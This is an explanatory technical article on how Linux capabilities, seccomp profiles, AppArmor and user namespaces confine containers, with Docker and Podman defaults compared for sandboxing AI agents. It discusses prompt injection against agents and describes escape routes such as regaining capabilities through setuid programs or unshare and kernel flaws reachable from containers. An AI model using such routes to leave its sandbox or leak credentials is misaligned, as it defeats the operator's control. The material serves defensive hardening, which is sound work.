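# Linux capabilities, seccomp profiles and rootless runtimes for containers that run AI agents

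## How Linux confines a process in a container

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. Many agents can run shell commands, which lets them install packages, compile code, edit files and start servers. Developers often run such an agent inside a Linux container so that a bad command damages the container rather than the host machine. Docker is the best-known engine for starting containers, and Podman is its main alternative. Both set default limits, which the user can override, on what a program in the container can request from the operating system. These limits depend mostly on the container's capabilities (named parts of the administrator's privileges), its seccomp profile (a filter on requests to the kernel), and whether the container's root user (the administrator account) is also root on the host.

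### Ordinary processes on a shared kernel

A container is a group of ordinary Linux processes that run on the host's kernel, whereas a virtual machine boots its own. When a program in the container opens a file or creates a socket, it makes a system call, which is a request to the kernel. The same kernel handles system calls from the host's own programs, so a process in the container can reach bugs in the host's kernel. The attack surface of a container is all the kernel and engine code that a process inside it can reach, and the settings described below mostly work by shrinking that surface.

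Two kernel features make this group of processes look like a separate machine. Namespaces give the group its own view of resources such as the process list, mounted filesystems, network interfaces and hostname. In an example from Red Hat's *Linux Capabilities and Seccomp*, a process can have ID 1 inside the container and a higher ID outside. Control groups (cgroups) limit the group's use of memory, processor time and other resources, so a runaway program in one container does not starve the rest of the host. Neither feature restricts which system calls a process can make, and some resources have no namespace. Red Hat lists the kernel and its modules, the /proc filesystem and the system clock among the resources a container can still access.

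### Capabilities

On traditional Unix, a process with user ID 0 (root) bypassed every permission check in the kernel, and any other process faced all of them. A web server that only needed to listen on port 80 had to start with every root privilege. Linux 2.2 began splitting root's power into separate units, called capabilities, that an administrator can grant or withhold one at a time. The Linux manual page *capabilities(7)* now lists 41 of them. CAP_NET_BIND_SERVICE lets a process listen on ports below 1024, CAP_CHOWN lets it change a file's owner, and CAP_SYS_TIME lets it set the clock. The split is meant to limit damage, so an attacker who takes over a program with two capabilities should be able to do less than one who takes over the same program running as full root.

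Linux divides root's powers very unevenly among capabilities, though. CAP_SYS_ADMIN alone covers mounting filesystems, setting the hostname, creating most kinds of namespace, managing disk quotas and dozens of other operations. According to the Linux man-pages, it could plausibly be called "the new root". Kernel developers have since added narrower capabilities for performance monitoring, for BPF programs (small programs that run inside the kernel) and for checkpointing processes, but CAP_SYS_ADMIN still grants all of those powers. The number of capabilities a container has is therefore a poor guide to its risk, because one capability can add more risk than all the others together.

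Each thread of a process carries five sets of capabilities:

- The effective set holds the capabilities that are switched on now. The kernel uses only this set when it checks a permission.
- The permitted set holds the capabilities that the thread may switch on.
- The inheritable set holds capabilities that can survive the start of a new program, if the program's file also lists them.
- The bounding set is an upper limit on what a thread can gain by starting a program. A thread can remove entries from it but can never put them back.
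- The ambient set, which arrived in Linux 4.3, carries capabilities across the start of an ordinary program by a user who is not root.

The sets matter at the moment when a process starts a new program, through the system call execve. The kernel then works out the new permitted set by a fixed rule:

new permitted = (inheritable AND file's inheritable) OR (file's permitted AND bounding) OR ambient

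When a process running as root starts a program, the kernel generally treats the program file's permitted and inheritable capability sets as full. The process's new permitted set then contains every capability in its inheritable or bounding set, and all of them take effect immediately. In practice, root in a container has whatever capabilities the engine left in the bounding set, and regains them with every program it starts.

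An ordinary program file carries no capabilities, so when a non-root user runs one, the process keeps only the capabilities in its ambient set, which is normally empty. The kernel also clears the effective, permitted and ambient sets when a process switches all its user IDs from root to something else. A container started as user 1000 therefore usually has no working capabilities, whatever the engine's default list contains.

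A process that has switched to a non-root user can sometimes regain its capabilities. The bounding set survives the change of user, and many container images include set-user-ID programs such as su or sudo, which run as their owner (root) whoever starts them. If the user can become root through such a program, the root rule applies again and the process regains every capability in the bounding set. Running an agent as a non-root user does reduce its privileges, but the agent may be able to reverse this unless something blocks this route.

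A process flag called no-new-privileges prevents a process from gaining privileges by starting a program. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *No New Privileges Flag*, a process that has set the flag cannot unset it, and all its children inherit it. Once it is set, set-user-ID bits no longer change the user when a program starts, and capabilities attached to a file no longer enter the permitted set. The flag does not remove privileges a process already has, so root in a container keeps its capabilities. A process that holds CAP_SETUID can also still change its user ID through a system call, because that does not start a new program. The flag is therefore most useful when the agent already runs as an ordinary user.

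### Seccomp

Capabilities govern only privileged operations. Most system calls need no privilege, so a process can still reach the kernel code behind them, even though a typical program never uses most of them. Seccomp (secure computing) blocks system calls. Its original strict mode allowed a process only to read, write, exit and return from a signal handler, which is enough for number-crunching and little else. Container engines use the later filter mode.

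Before the container's program starts, the container engine loads a filter into the kernel. The filter is a small program written for the Berkeley Packet Filter (BPF), a simple instruction set originally designed to filter network packets. The process that installs it must either hold CAP_SYS_ADMIN or have set no-new-privileges. Otherwise, an ordinary user could apply a malicious filter to a set-user-ID program and make it misbehave. The kernel then runs the filter before carrying out each system call. According to the Linux man page *seccomp(2)*, the filter receives a read-only record with four kinds of information: the system call number, a code for the processor architecture, the address of the instruction that made the call, and up to six raw 64-bit arguments. The filter returns an action that determines whether the kernel carries out the call, skips it and returns an error, or kills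 the thread or the whole process. Other actions log the call or pass it to a supervising process for a decision.

Child processes inherit the seccomp filter, and it stays in place when they start new programs. If an agent opens a shell that starts Python, and Python starts a compiler, the same filter applies to all of them. A process can add more filters if the existing ones allow the system call needed to install them. When filters return different results for a system call, the kernel applies the strictest, so adding filters cannot loosen the confinement.

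In container engines, the filter comes from a seccomp profile, a file of rules that the engine's software compiles to BPF. Docker's default profile is an allowlist, which returns an error for any system call it doesn't explicitly allow. The Linux man-pages strongly recommend this design over a list of forbidden calls, because kernel developers keep adding system calls and such a list is out of date as soon as they add a dangerous one. A filter must also check the architecture code, because the same number can mean different calls under different calling conventions on one processor. Without that check, the filter may block a call under one convention but allow it under another.

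Seccomp's main limit is that a filter can check a system call's six arguments only as raw values. It can test a plain number, but if an argument is a pointer, meaning the address of data in the process's memory, the filter cannot read the data at that address. File paths are always passed as pointers. A seccomp profile can therefore forbid opening files entirely or with certain flags, but it cannot allow access to a project directory while refusing access to the password file.

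Kernel developers deliberately prevented seccomp filters from following pointers, so a filter cannot read a file path passed to a system call. If it could, a second thread in the same process could swap the path after the check and before the kernel used it. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* describes the restriction as protection against this race. A supervising process can read the caller's memory itself, but it must then work from its own copy of the data to avoid the same race.

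A seccomp filter can check the numbers passed to a system call, but it cannot read data behind a pointer. The first argument of the call that creates a socket is a number for the address family, so Docker's default profile can block the family for the kernel's cryptographic interface and still permit ordinary internet sockets. Docker added this block after a 2026 flaw in that interface allowed privilege escalation (CVE-2026-31431). Some older architectures also offer a combined call, socketcall, which passes the same arguments through a pointer. A filter cannot tell which family is being requested there, so Docker denies socketcall entirely.

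System call filtering reduces the kernel code that a program can reach, but it "isn't a sandbox", according to the Linux kernel documentation. Another mechanism has to control which files the program may access.

### Linux Security Modules and user namespaces

Linux controls access to particular objects partly through ordinary file permissions and partly through Linux Security Modules (LSMs). *Linux Security Modules*, by Smalley, Fraser and Vance, describes the framework as a set of hooks at critical points in the kernel's code. When the kernel is about to act on an object such as a file, a socket or a process, it calls the hook, and any active module can refuse the action. AppArmor and SELinux are the modules that matter most for containers. By the time a hook runs, the kernel has generally followed the system call's pointers and found the real object, so an LSM can tell one file from another,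 which a seccomp filter cannot do. The capability logic is also a security module, the first to register, though people rarely count it as one.

Docker generates an AppArmor profile named docker-default and applies it to containers automatically. This helps only on hosts that run AppArmor.

Rootless engines rely on user namespaces, a kernel feature that maps user IDs inside a container to different IDs on the host, so that a process can be root inside and an ordinary user outside. According to the Linux man page *user_namespaces(7)*, the process's capabilities then apply only to resources that belong to the namespace, so it cannot set the clock or load a kernel module.

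### One request through the layers

Suppose a process running as root in a default Docker container tries to mount a disk partition on a directory by making the system call `mount`. According to *mount(2)* in the Linux man-pages, the call takes five arguments: the source, the target directory, the filesystem type, a number holding flags, and a block of options. All but the flags are pointers.

The seccomp filter runs first and checks the number of the system call. In a default container, no rule allows the call, so the filter returns an error before the kernel reads the path, the filesystem type or anything else in the process's memory.

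If the operator has switched seccomp off, perhaps to get a debugger working, the kernel handles a mount call by copying in the type, the source and up to a page of options, then looking up the target directory. In the kernel source that Android publishes, the LSM hook for mounting runs next, before the capability check. The Linux kernel documentation gives the general order of modules as capabilities first and a major module such as SELinux last, but mount makes its main capability check separately. An older copy of Docker's documentation, in the repository of Google's Fuchsia operating system, shows the docker-default AppArmor profile with the line "deny mount", so on a host with AppArmor the hook would probably refuse the call.

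Without AppArmor, the mount request reaches the capability check. The process needs CAP_SYS_ADMIN in the user namespace that owns its view of the filesystem. Docker does not grant this capability by default, so the kernel returns "operation not permitted". If a process does have the capability, the kernel makes a further check that depends on the filesystem type. Root inside a user namespace can mount a temporary in-memory filesystem, but mounting a real disk requires CAP_SYS_ADMIN in the host's initial user namespace. Docker starts a privileged container with all capabilities, access to host devices and no default seccomp or AppArmor confinement. If the engine runs as root, such a container passes all these checks and the mount succeeds.

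Docker's seccomp filter blocks mount and many other system calls that, as Docker notes, a capability already gates. One reason to keep both checks is that the filter stops a mount call before any of the kernel's mount code runs. The capability check comes only after the kernel has copied strings and resolved a path for the caller, so a process with no capabilities could reach a bug in that code.

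Each layer also has gaps that another can cover. Since Linux 3.8, a process on a kernel with standard settings needs no capability to create a user namespace, and it holds a full set of capabilities inside that namespace, including CAP_SYS_ADMIN. It can then pass the capability check on mount, at least for the filesystem types that a namespace permits, and reach mounting code that only root could previously use. Docker's seccomp profile blocks the calls that would create the namespace. AppArmor can tell a write to a dangerous control file under /proc from a write to a log file, which seccomp cannot do.

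Overlapping layers cannot stop every attack, because seccomp, capabilities and LSMs all run inside the kernel they protect. If the code behind a permitted system call has a flaw that can be reached without privilege and without breaking an LSM rule, none of these layers will block the attack. An attacker who gains control of kernel memory that way can disable them. Overlap also makes it harder to tell which setting stopped a failed attack, since a default container may have blocked it at any of several points.

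### What changes when an agent gives the commands

In a web server's container, the kernel settings are a second line of defence, because an attacker must first find a flaw that lets them run code. An agent container, which executes commands chosen by an AI model, lacks that first barrier because it is meant to run arbitrary code. It is therefore sensible to assume that a hostile program can run inside it at any time, with whatever user ID and capabilities the operator gave the agent.

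Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) reach a similar position in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*. They treat the language model as an operating system treats a user, as an untrusted actor whose every action must be checked by something else. Instructions in a prompt do not count as a check, because the model processes security guidance in the agent's text files like any other text, and later text can override it.

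The commands an agent will run are also unknown in advance. An operator can use the kernel's seccomp logging action to record a web server's system calls for a week, then forbid all others. An agent has no fixed set of calls to record. Pirch and colleagues observe that even a "skill", a written recipe that users add to an agent, does not determine what the agent will do, because the model picks tools at run time and may pick differently with another task or context. A coding agent might need a debugger for one task and a database for the next. A profile tight enough to remove much of the attack surface may break an unforeseen task, so broad defaults are more tempting for agents than for most other workloads.

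An agent reads web pages, bug reports, source code and the output of its own commands. An attacker can plant instructions in any of these, which is known as prompt injection. Pirch and colleagues examined four agents (OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw) and found that all four fed trusted and untrusted data into the same model context. All four also ran their file access controls at the same privilege level as the code that processed the input, so an attack that subverted that code was well placed to subvert the controls too. Kernel settings do not have this weakness because the kernel applies them regardless of what the model has read.

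The study covers personal assistants in the style of OpenClaw, which connect to a user's mail, calendar and files. It leaves out coding agents on the grounds that their environments are more tightly controlled. That reasoning is fair for a hosted service but less convincing for a developer who starts a coding agent in a container on a laptop. The failure findings would need to be tested on coding agents before being applied to them. The threat model already applies, because it requires only a model that reads outside text and a shell that runs the model's commands.

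Kernel settings can make it harder for a process to break out of the container and take over the host, but they do little to protect what the operator has deliberately put inside. An agent that holds a cloud password and has an open network connection can leak the password with an ordinary web request, using system calls that nearly every program needs.

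## The capabilities Docker and Podman grant by default

An operator can remove capabilities from a container with one option when starting it, but almost no one does, according to Red Hat's guide to dropping capabilities. An agent running as root therefore usually has the engine's default capabilities. Docker grants 14 of Linux's 41 capabilities by default. Podman currently grants 11, all of which are also on Docker's list.

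The table combines the list in Docker's source code with the one in Arch Linux's *containers.conf(5)*, the manual page for the file that sets Podman's defaults. Red Hat's *oci-seccomp-bpf-hook doesn't work well* includes a system report from a Red Hat Enterprise Linux (RHEL) 10.0 machine with Podman 5.4.0, which lists the same 11 capabilities for Podman. The names omit the CAP_ prefix, and the bit is the capability's number in the kernel.

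| Docker default | Bit | What it permits | Also in Podman's default? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHOWN | 0 | Change the owner and group of any file | Yes |
| DAC_OVERRIDE | 1 | Bypass read, write and execute permission checks on files | Yes |
| FOWNER | 3 | Change the mode, timestamps and access lists of other users' files | Yes |
| FSETID | 4 | Keep set-user-ID and set-group-ID bits when modifying a file | Yes |
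| KILL | 5 | Send signals to other users' processes | Yes |
| SETGID | 6 | Switch to any group | Yes |
| SETUID | 7 | Switch to any user | Yes |
| SETPCAP | 8 | Remove entries from its own bounding set, or copy them to its inheritable set | Yes |
| NET_BIND_SERVICE | 10 | Listen on ports below 1024 | Yes |
| NET_RAW | 13 | Open raw and packet sockets | No |
| SYS_CHROOT | 18 | Change its root directory with chroot | Yes, after a temporary removal |
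| MKNOD | 27 | Create device nodes | No |
| AUDIT_WRITE | 29 | Write records to the kernel's audit log | No |
| SETFCAP | 31 | Attach capabilities to program files | Yes |

Neither engine grants CAP_SYS_ADMIN or the capabilities for loading kernel modules and reconfiguring the network. Their default sets differ by only three capabilities, and both withhold 27.

Docker's list has also been stable. The release notes for versions 29.1 to 29.10.1, which run to 24 November 2026, list several changes to the default seccomp and AppArmor profiles but none to the default capabilities (Docker, 2026). Podman has changed its list at least three times.

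### Reading a capability bitmask

The kernel stores a capability set as a bitmask with one bit per capability. Any process can read its own sets, in hexadecimal, from /proc/self/status. Molenaar (2021), in *Change in rootful userns container capabilities?*, used this file to find out why a container running the WireGuard VPN failed with a "permission denied" error after an upgrade from Podman 2.1.1 to 2.2.1. A test container had the mask a80425fb under the old version and 800405fb under the new one. The older mask holds the same 14 capabilities as Docker's list, so a default Docker container has it too.

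Each pair of hexadecimal digits covers eight bits, starting from the right. The older mask decodes like this:

- fb is 11111011 in binary, which sets bits 0 to 7 except bit 2. These are the seven capabilities from CHOWN to SETUID.
- 25 is 00100101, which sets bits 8, 10 and 13: SETPCAP, NET_BIND_SERVICE and NET_RAW.
- 04 is 00000100, which sets bit 18: SYS_CHROOT.
- a8 is 10101000, which sets bits 27, 29 and 31: MKNOD, AUDIT_WRITE and SETFCAP.

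In the newer mask, 25 has become 05, which lacks bit 13, and a8 has become 80, which keeps only bit 31. An exclusive OR picks out the bits that differ:

0xa80425fb XOR 0x800405fb = 0x28002000 (bits 13, 27 and 29)

Podman had therefore removed NET_RAW, MKNOD and AUDIT_WRITE. If it had removed SYS_CHROOT as well, the mask would have been 800005fb.

CapBnd, the bounding set, is the line to check in an agent container, even if the agent runs as an ordinary user. Molenaar's containers also had the full mask on the inheritable set's line, which is no longer normal. Raman backported a fix to Debian in *do not set the inheritable capabilities* because the behaviour let an attacker gain extra capabilities through certain program files (CVE-2022-27649).

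### NET_RAW

Raw and packet sockets let a program read the traffic that reaches its network interface and send packets it has built itself, including packets with a false sender address. The container's network namespace usually keeps the program away from the host's real network. According to Red Hat's guide, the risk is to other containers on the same virtual network. For example, if a developer puts an agent and a test database on one Docker network, the agent's root user may be able to spy on the database's traffic or impersonate the database.

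Podman's developers have given two reasons for removing CAP_NET_RAW. In the announcement for version 4.4, they called it very dangerous because hand-built packets could trigger errors in the kernel's network code. Daniel Walsh, a Red Hat engineer who works on Podman, later replied to Molenaar that researchers had reported several vulnerabilities that let users with the capability escape the network of certain VPNs.

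CVE-2020-14386 was an arithmetic error in Linux's packet socket code that let a process corrupt kernel memory and gain root on the host. A process needs CAP_NET_RAW to open a packet socket. Docker grants this capability by default, so root in a default Docker container could reach the faulty code on a vulnerable kernel. Removing the capability prevents this unless the process can create a new user namespace and gain CAP_NET_RAW there.

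Walsh saw ping as the only legitimate reason to grant NET_RAW by default. The traditional ping program opens a raw socket, so it fails with "operation not permitted" when NET_RAW is dropped, as Fedora Magazine demonstrated. Linux has since gained a kind of socket that can send only echo requests, the messages ping uses. The sysctl net.ipv4.ping_group_range (a kernel setting that can be changed while the system runs) sets the range of group IDs that may open one.

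A process outside the chosen range still cannot ping this way. Ray and Jędrzejewski-Szmek (2019), in *Enable net.ipv4.ping_group_range in the kernel*, proposed covering every group in Fedora 31, partly so that ping would work in rootless Podman containers. Podman's announcement gave the range as "0 0", which admits only root's group, so an agent running as user and group 1000 would fall outside it. According to a message in *PATCH RFC*, a mailing-list thread about the container networking tool passt, Alpine Linux has used 999 to 59999, which leaves out root's group.

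The current containers.conf manual lists no default sysctls, but the log in Red Hat's RHEL 10.0 report shows a container successfully pinging github.com. Unless the test added NET_RAW, ping works in that setup without it.

Some programs have no such substitute. Molenaar's VPN container failed because its setup script ran the firewall tool iptables, which opened raw sockets to communicate with the kernel. The error message did not mention the capability, and Molenaar found the cause only by tracing the program's system calls. He solved the problem by adding NET_RAW back for that container only. Packet-capture tools such as tcpdump also need NET_RAW. A coding agent will seldom use these tools, but an agent that debugs networks or tests security might use them daily.

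### MKNOD and AUDIT_WRITE

Docker grants MKNOD by default, which lets a container create device nodes, the special files through which programs reach disks and other hardware. Podman does not grant it, because its developers consider it dangerous and the engine already creates the nodes a container normally needs. Under Docker, a control group separately limits which devices the container can use, so creating a node for the host's disk does not by itself give access to the disk. Removing MKNOD mostly breaks software that builds a complete Linux file tree, including its device directory. If a program only needs to use a particular device, the operator can pass it in with the --device option.

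CAP_AUDIT_WRITE lets a process add records to the kernel's audit log, which administrators use to reconstruct logins and changes of privilege. The log has no namespace, so a container's records go into the host's log. Red Hat therefore recommends withholding the capability, because the processes inside a container are probably not trusted. An agent that has followed a planted instruction is a good example of such a process. According to Podman's announcement, an SSH server in a container might need the capability, and Red Hat lists login programs, su and sudo among the few programs that write to the log. If a program does need the capability, the only option in Podman is to add it back.

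Walsh wrote in January 2021 that Podman's developers had heard very few complaints about removing these two capabilities. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because a user who hits the error can add the capability back without reporting it.

### SYS_CHROOT and the source of Podman's list

Podman's removal of a fourth default capability, SYS_CHROOT, caused more trouble than the first three. This capability lets a process call chroot, which makes a chosen directory the root of the process's file tree. The announcement for version 4.4 justified the removal by saying that very few containers had ever needed the call. The container for Buildah, a tool that builds container images and shares much of Podman's code, did need it. In February 2023, Jia's bug report *Error* described Buildah failing inside a container on test versions of RHEL 8.8 and 9.2. Giuseppe Scrivano, another Podman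 developer, traced the failure to a code change of 22 November 2022 that had dropped SYS_CHROOT.

Scrivano and Walsh at first preferred to keep the tighter default and tell affected users to add the capability themselves, a fix that worked in Jia's test. The following month, Arch Linux users got permission errors in rootless containers, and the maintainers closed Arch Linux's *rootless fail with permission errors* (2023) after concluding that the change was intentional. Red Hat then restored SYS_CHROOT, according to a changelog entry of 21 March in a package published by AlmaLinux (2023), a rebuild of RHEL. The entry cites the Buildah bug.

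Red Hat could do this without changing Podman's code because Podman's list has two main sources. One is built into a library that Podman shares with Buildah. The other is the file containers.conf, in which a Linux distribution can ship its own list to override the built-in one. According to Podman's announcement, Fedora, RHEL and CentOS already shipped a list of ten capabilities in this file, and version 4.4 would make the same ten the built-in default everywhere else.

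The same version of Podman can therefore grant different capabilities on two machines. A second bug report with the same title, Red Hat's *Error*, contains good evidence of this. On 4 April 2023 a tester ran Buildah in a container on RHEL 8.8, and chroot failed. Three days later the same test passed with the same Podman and Buildah packages. The tester had changed only the package that supplies containers.conf, apart from a minor kernel update.

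The figure of ten in the 4.4 announcement is therefore out of date. Ubuntu 24.04's manual lists the same 11 capabilities as the current manual. Debian 12's manual has an older list of 13, which includes NET_RAW, MKNOD and AUDIT_WRITE but omits SETFCAP. A manual page can lag behind the software, so "podman info", which prints the defaults in force, is a better guide to a particular machine.

Users and administrators can change the list too. Arch Linux's manual describes a main configuration file that Podman looks for first in the user's configuration directory, then in /etc, then in /usr/share, and smaller files that can add to or override it. A new list normally replaces the old one completely, so administrators who write a default list containing only NET_RAW to restore ping will remove all the other defaults unless they also set the file to append. On Mac and Windows, Podman runs in a virtual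 machine, and the administrator has to edit the file inside that machine.

### What both engines keep

Most of the 11 shared capabilities concern files and users, and an agent needs them mainly to install packages. A package manager such as apt or dnf uses CHOWN to assign the files it unpacks to various system users. It may then need FOWNER to set permissions on files it no longer owns, and FSETID to preserve set-user-ID bits on programs such as sudo. Some packages need SETFCAP to attach capabilities to a program file. DAC_OVERRIDE lets the package manager write to directories whose permissions would otherwise stop it, and apt uses SETUID and SETGID to switch to a less privileged user while it downloads.

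Red Hat's guide advises operators to drop CHOWN and FSETID if a container does not install software, and suggests that FOWNER and SETFCAP are useful mainly during installation or image building. In the guide, Steve Grubb, a security standards expert at Red Hat, says of DAC_OVERRIDE that "nothing should need this". The guide's advice suits a production web server, whose packages are already in its image. A coding agent often installs a compiler or a library during a task, so it needs privileges at runtime that a server needs only at build time.

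The same capabilities give root almost complete control inside the container. With DAC_OVERRIDE, it can read any file there regardless of permissions, including another program's stored passwords. With SETUID, it can become any user. With SETFCAP, it can attach capabilities to a program so that an ordinary user in the container can run the program with them, within the limits of the bounding set. Running two services as different users in one container therefore can't be relied on to protect them from an agent running as root.

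Shared directories extend this control to the host. If a rootful engine mounts a project directory without a user namespace, root in the container has the same user ID as root on the host, and DAC_OVERRIDE, which both Docker and Podman grant by default, applies to every file in that directory. The agent can then overwrite files there that belong to any host user, unless the mount is read-only or an LSM blocks the write. Files it creates there belong to root on the host.

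Three of the shared capabilities pose less risk. Red Hat puts KILL at the low end of its danger scale. SETPCAP is partly a safety feature, since a program can use it to shrink its own bounding set. NET_BIND_SERVICE could let a rogue program pose as a standard service such as SSH, but a separate network namespace makes that program harder to reach from outside.

### Why Docker keeps the longer list

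Docker has removed much of the need for two of its default capabilities, NET_RAW and NET_BIND_SERVICE. According to *containers and low ports* (raesene, 2021), many images once ran as root just to listen on low ports, and Docker granted NET_BIND_SERVICE to allow this. Linux 4.11 added a sysctl that lets an administrator open those ports to every user. Justin Cormack of Docker proposed enabling both this setting and the one for ping by default. In the commit message, Cormack described pinging and listening on low ports as safe operations that Linux can now allow without any capability. By July 2021, the current Docker release enabled both settings but still granted both capabilities by default.

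The commit message is about helping non-root users and gives no argument for or against keeping the capabilities. Compatibility is the most likely reason for keeping them. Datadog Security Labs' *container security fundamentals part 3* describes Docker's set as designed to let most workloads run while withholding capabilities that could lead to privilege escalation. Datadog's *Kernel capabilities in Linux should only be granted when necessary*, which draws on an industry security benchmark, calls removing NET_RAW good practice in most circumstances but warns that it may affect some networking tools. Docker also does not apply its ping setting to containers in a user namespace, so ping may still depend on NET_RAW in those containers.

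Docker has a reasonable case for caution. Its users run a huge number of old images, and a failure like Molenaar's is hard to diagnose because the error message does not name the missing capability. The SYS_CHROOT episode also suggests that maintainers can misjudge which programs a cut will affect. But Podman has left NET_RAW, MKNOD and AUDIT_WRITE out of its defaults on many systems for more than five years and has not restored them, although it did restore SYS_CHROOT.

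Podman's defaults look better for a typical coding agent, which is more likely than a web server to run hostile code as root and rarely needs to forge packets, create device nodes or write audit records. A Docker user can get the same 11 capabilities by dropping the three that allow those actions when starting the container. If a task fails without one of them, the operator can restore it by starting a new container.

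## The system calls Docker and Podman block by default

Podman grants fewer capabilities than Docker by default, but its default seccomp profile lets a process create a new user namespace and call `mount`. Docker's profile blocks both unless the container has CAP_SYS_ADMIN. This difference makes Podman's shorter capability list less protective, because a process that creates a user namespace gains a full set of capabilities inside that namespace.

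### How Docker's profile works

An older copy of Docker's *profiles/seccomp/default.json* refuses system calls by default with error 1, "operation not permitted", and then lists exceptions. Most of the exceptions name calls that every process may make, such as `read` and `write`. The others allow a call only under some condition, such as a particular argument value, a recent enough kernel, a certain processor type or a capability that the container holds. According to the package documentation on pkg.go.dev, Docker evaluates the kernel, processor and capability conditions when it generates the profile for a container. The filter that the kernel receives therefore does not check capabilities.

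The default profile of containerd, a lower-level program that Docker and many Kubernetes clusters use to run containers, is a good guide to Docker's. martinetd (2024) listed the differences between Docker's profile and Podman's in *update defaults to current docker rules*, and containerd's profile agrees with Docker's on every call in that list. The main difference between containerd's profile and Docker's is the rule for sockets, which Docker has since tightened.

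The default seccomp profile in containerd lists 363 system calls that every container can make with any arguments. Many of these are variants for 32-bit programs, such as `chown32`, so a 64-bit program can use fewer than 363.

Some calls are too useful to refuse and too powerful to allow in every form. For example, `clone` creates processes and threads, so almost every program needs it, but it can also put the new process in new namespaces. The caller asks for these by setting bits in a number called flags. Seven of the bits request a new mount, hostname, inter-process communication, user, process, network or control-group namespace. Added together they make the mask 0x7E020000, and the profile allows the call only if

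flags AND 0x7E020000 = 0

Starting an ordinary thread sets none of the seven bits, so the filter allows the call. Requesting a user namespace sets the bit 0x10000000, so the filter blocks the call.

The newer call `clone3` can do the same things, but it passes its flags through a pointer to memory that a filter cannot read. The profile therefore blocks `clone3` entirely, but returns the error "function not implemented" instead of "operation not permitted". The C library then treats the kernel as too old to have `clone3` and falls back to `clone`, whose flags the filter can check. Docker's profile, which is part of Moby, the open-source project behind Docker Engine, has the same rule.

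The default profiles allow only five values for `personality`, a call that makes Linux imitate another system or an older version of itself. Docker's documentation describes the other values as "not inherently dangerous" but poorly tested, and so a likely source of kernel flaws.

An allowlist also needs upkeep because it blocks every new system call until someone adds it. In an update for kernels 5.12 to 5.16, Lukic (2022) allowed three new calls in all containers, including one for waiting on several locks at once. The update allowed two others, for changing mounts and disk quotas, in containers with CAP_SYS_ADMIN.

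### Adding a capability also widens the filter

When containerd builds the filter, it reads the container's bounding set and adds calls to match. CAP_SYS_TIME opens the calls that set the clock, and CAP_SYS_MODULE opens those that load and unload kernel modules. CAP_SYS_ADMIN opens 23 calls, far more than any other capability:

- for namespaces: `clone` with any flags, `clone3`, `unshare` and `setns`
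- for filesystems: `mount`, `umount`, `umount2` and seven newer mount calls
- for watching the system: `bpf`, `perf_event_open`, `lookup_dcookie`, `fanotify_init` and `syslog`
- for names and quotas: `sethostname`, `setdomainname`, `quotactl` and `quotactl_fd`

When an operator adds CAP_SYS_ADMIN to fix one failing mount, the process therefore passes the kernel's checks for that capability, and the seccomp filter also stops blocking those 23 calls.

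Running the agent as an ordinary user only partly undoes this. A direct call to `mount` fails, but the user can still call `unshare`, because containerd based the filter on the bounding set, which contains CAP_SYS_ADMIN. By calling `unshare`, the user can usually gain every capability inside a new user namespace.

A narrower capability than CAP_SYS_ADMIN is often enough. CAP_PERFMON unblocks only `perf_event_open`, which profilers use, and CAP_BPF unblocks only `bpf`. A coding agent that has to measure a program's performance should get CAP_PERFMON.

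Dropping capabilities narrows the filter much less than adding them widens it. Of the 14 capabilities Docker grants by default, only CAP_SYS_CHROOT has a rule in containerd's file, and that rule allows one system call, `chroot`. An operator who drops all 14 removes a lot of privilege, but the process can still make nearly all the same calls.

### What the blocked calls do

The table groups the main blocked calls by purpose. The reasons come from Docker's documentation, and the last column lists the capabilities that unblock the calls in containerd's file.

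| Purpose | Examples | Reason for blocking | Capability that opens them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel modules | `init_module`, `delete_module` | They change the running kernel | SYS_MODULE |
| Starting another kernel | `kexec_load` | It loads a new kernel for later use | None |
| Mounts and namespaces | `mount`, `unshare`, `setns` | These should be privileged operations | SYS_ADMIN |
| Clock | `settimeofday`, `clock_settime` | The host and its containers share one clock | SYS_TIME |
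| Keyring | `add_key`, `keyctl`, `request_key` | The kernel's store of keys has no namespace | None |
| Profiling | `perf_event_open` | It could leak information about the host | PERFMON or SYS_ADMIN |
| BPF programs | `bpf` | It could leave a program in the kernel | BPF or SYS_ADMIN |
| Accounting | `acct` | A container could switch off its own accounting | SYS_PACCT |
| File handles | `open_by_handle_at` | An old container breakout used it | DAC_READ_SEARCH |
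| io_uring | `io_uring_setup`, `io_uring_enter` | Flaws in it have allowed container breakouts | None |

The filter matters most for calls that the kernel does not also guard with a capability. Without it, an agent running as an ordinary user could normally use the keyring and io_uring and create user namespaces.

### Tracing and the kernel version

Debuggers rely on `ptrace`, which lets one process read and change another's memory. Docker's profile blocks it on kernels older than 4.8 unless the container has CAP_SYS_PTRACE. On those kernels, a tracing process could change another process's system call after the filter had approved it, and the kernel did not run the filter again. Linux 4.8 fixed this. containerd checks the kernel version and, from 4.8 onwards, allows `ptrace` and two related calls that read and write another process's memory.

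Docker's table of blocked calls is misleading because it lists the two memory calls as blocked without mentioning the kernel version, although martinetd found that Docker treats all three calls alike.

On recent kernels, a coding agent can usually debug its own programs under Docker's default seccomp profile. An operator who turns seccomp off for this purpose probably removes the whole filter unnecessarily. Most debugging also doesn't need CAP_SYS_PTRACE, which lets a process trace other users' programs in the container.

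If a debugger still fails, AppArmor may be the cause. According to Docker's release notes (2026), Docker's default AppArmor profile stopped processes in the same container from tracing each other on some hosts, including those running recent Ubuntu releases. Docker fixed this in version 29.10.1 on 24 November 2026.

Podman 3's default seccomp profile did not allow `ptrace`, but Podman's newer profile allows it on every kernel. Pyrgiotis (2024), in *Add Podman's default seccomp policy*, copied the newer profile into another project for this reason.

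### Why Docker blocked io_uring

io_uring is a fast interface for reading and writing files and network connections. A program puts a batch of requests in memory that it shares with the kernel, and the kernel works through them without a separate system call for each. Databases and busy servers benefit most.

The only reason Docker's documentation gives for blocking the three io_uring calls is that attackers can exploit vulnerabilities in the interface to break out of containers. The documentation does not name any particular vulnerability or give their number. According to martinetd, Docker added the block in response to security recommendations.

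io_uring also fits badly with seccomp. The filter sees the calls that set up and run the queue but not the requests inside it, so a rule about an ordinary system call does not cover the same operation when a program requests it through io_uring.

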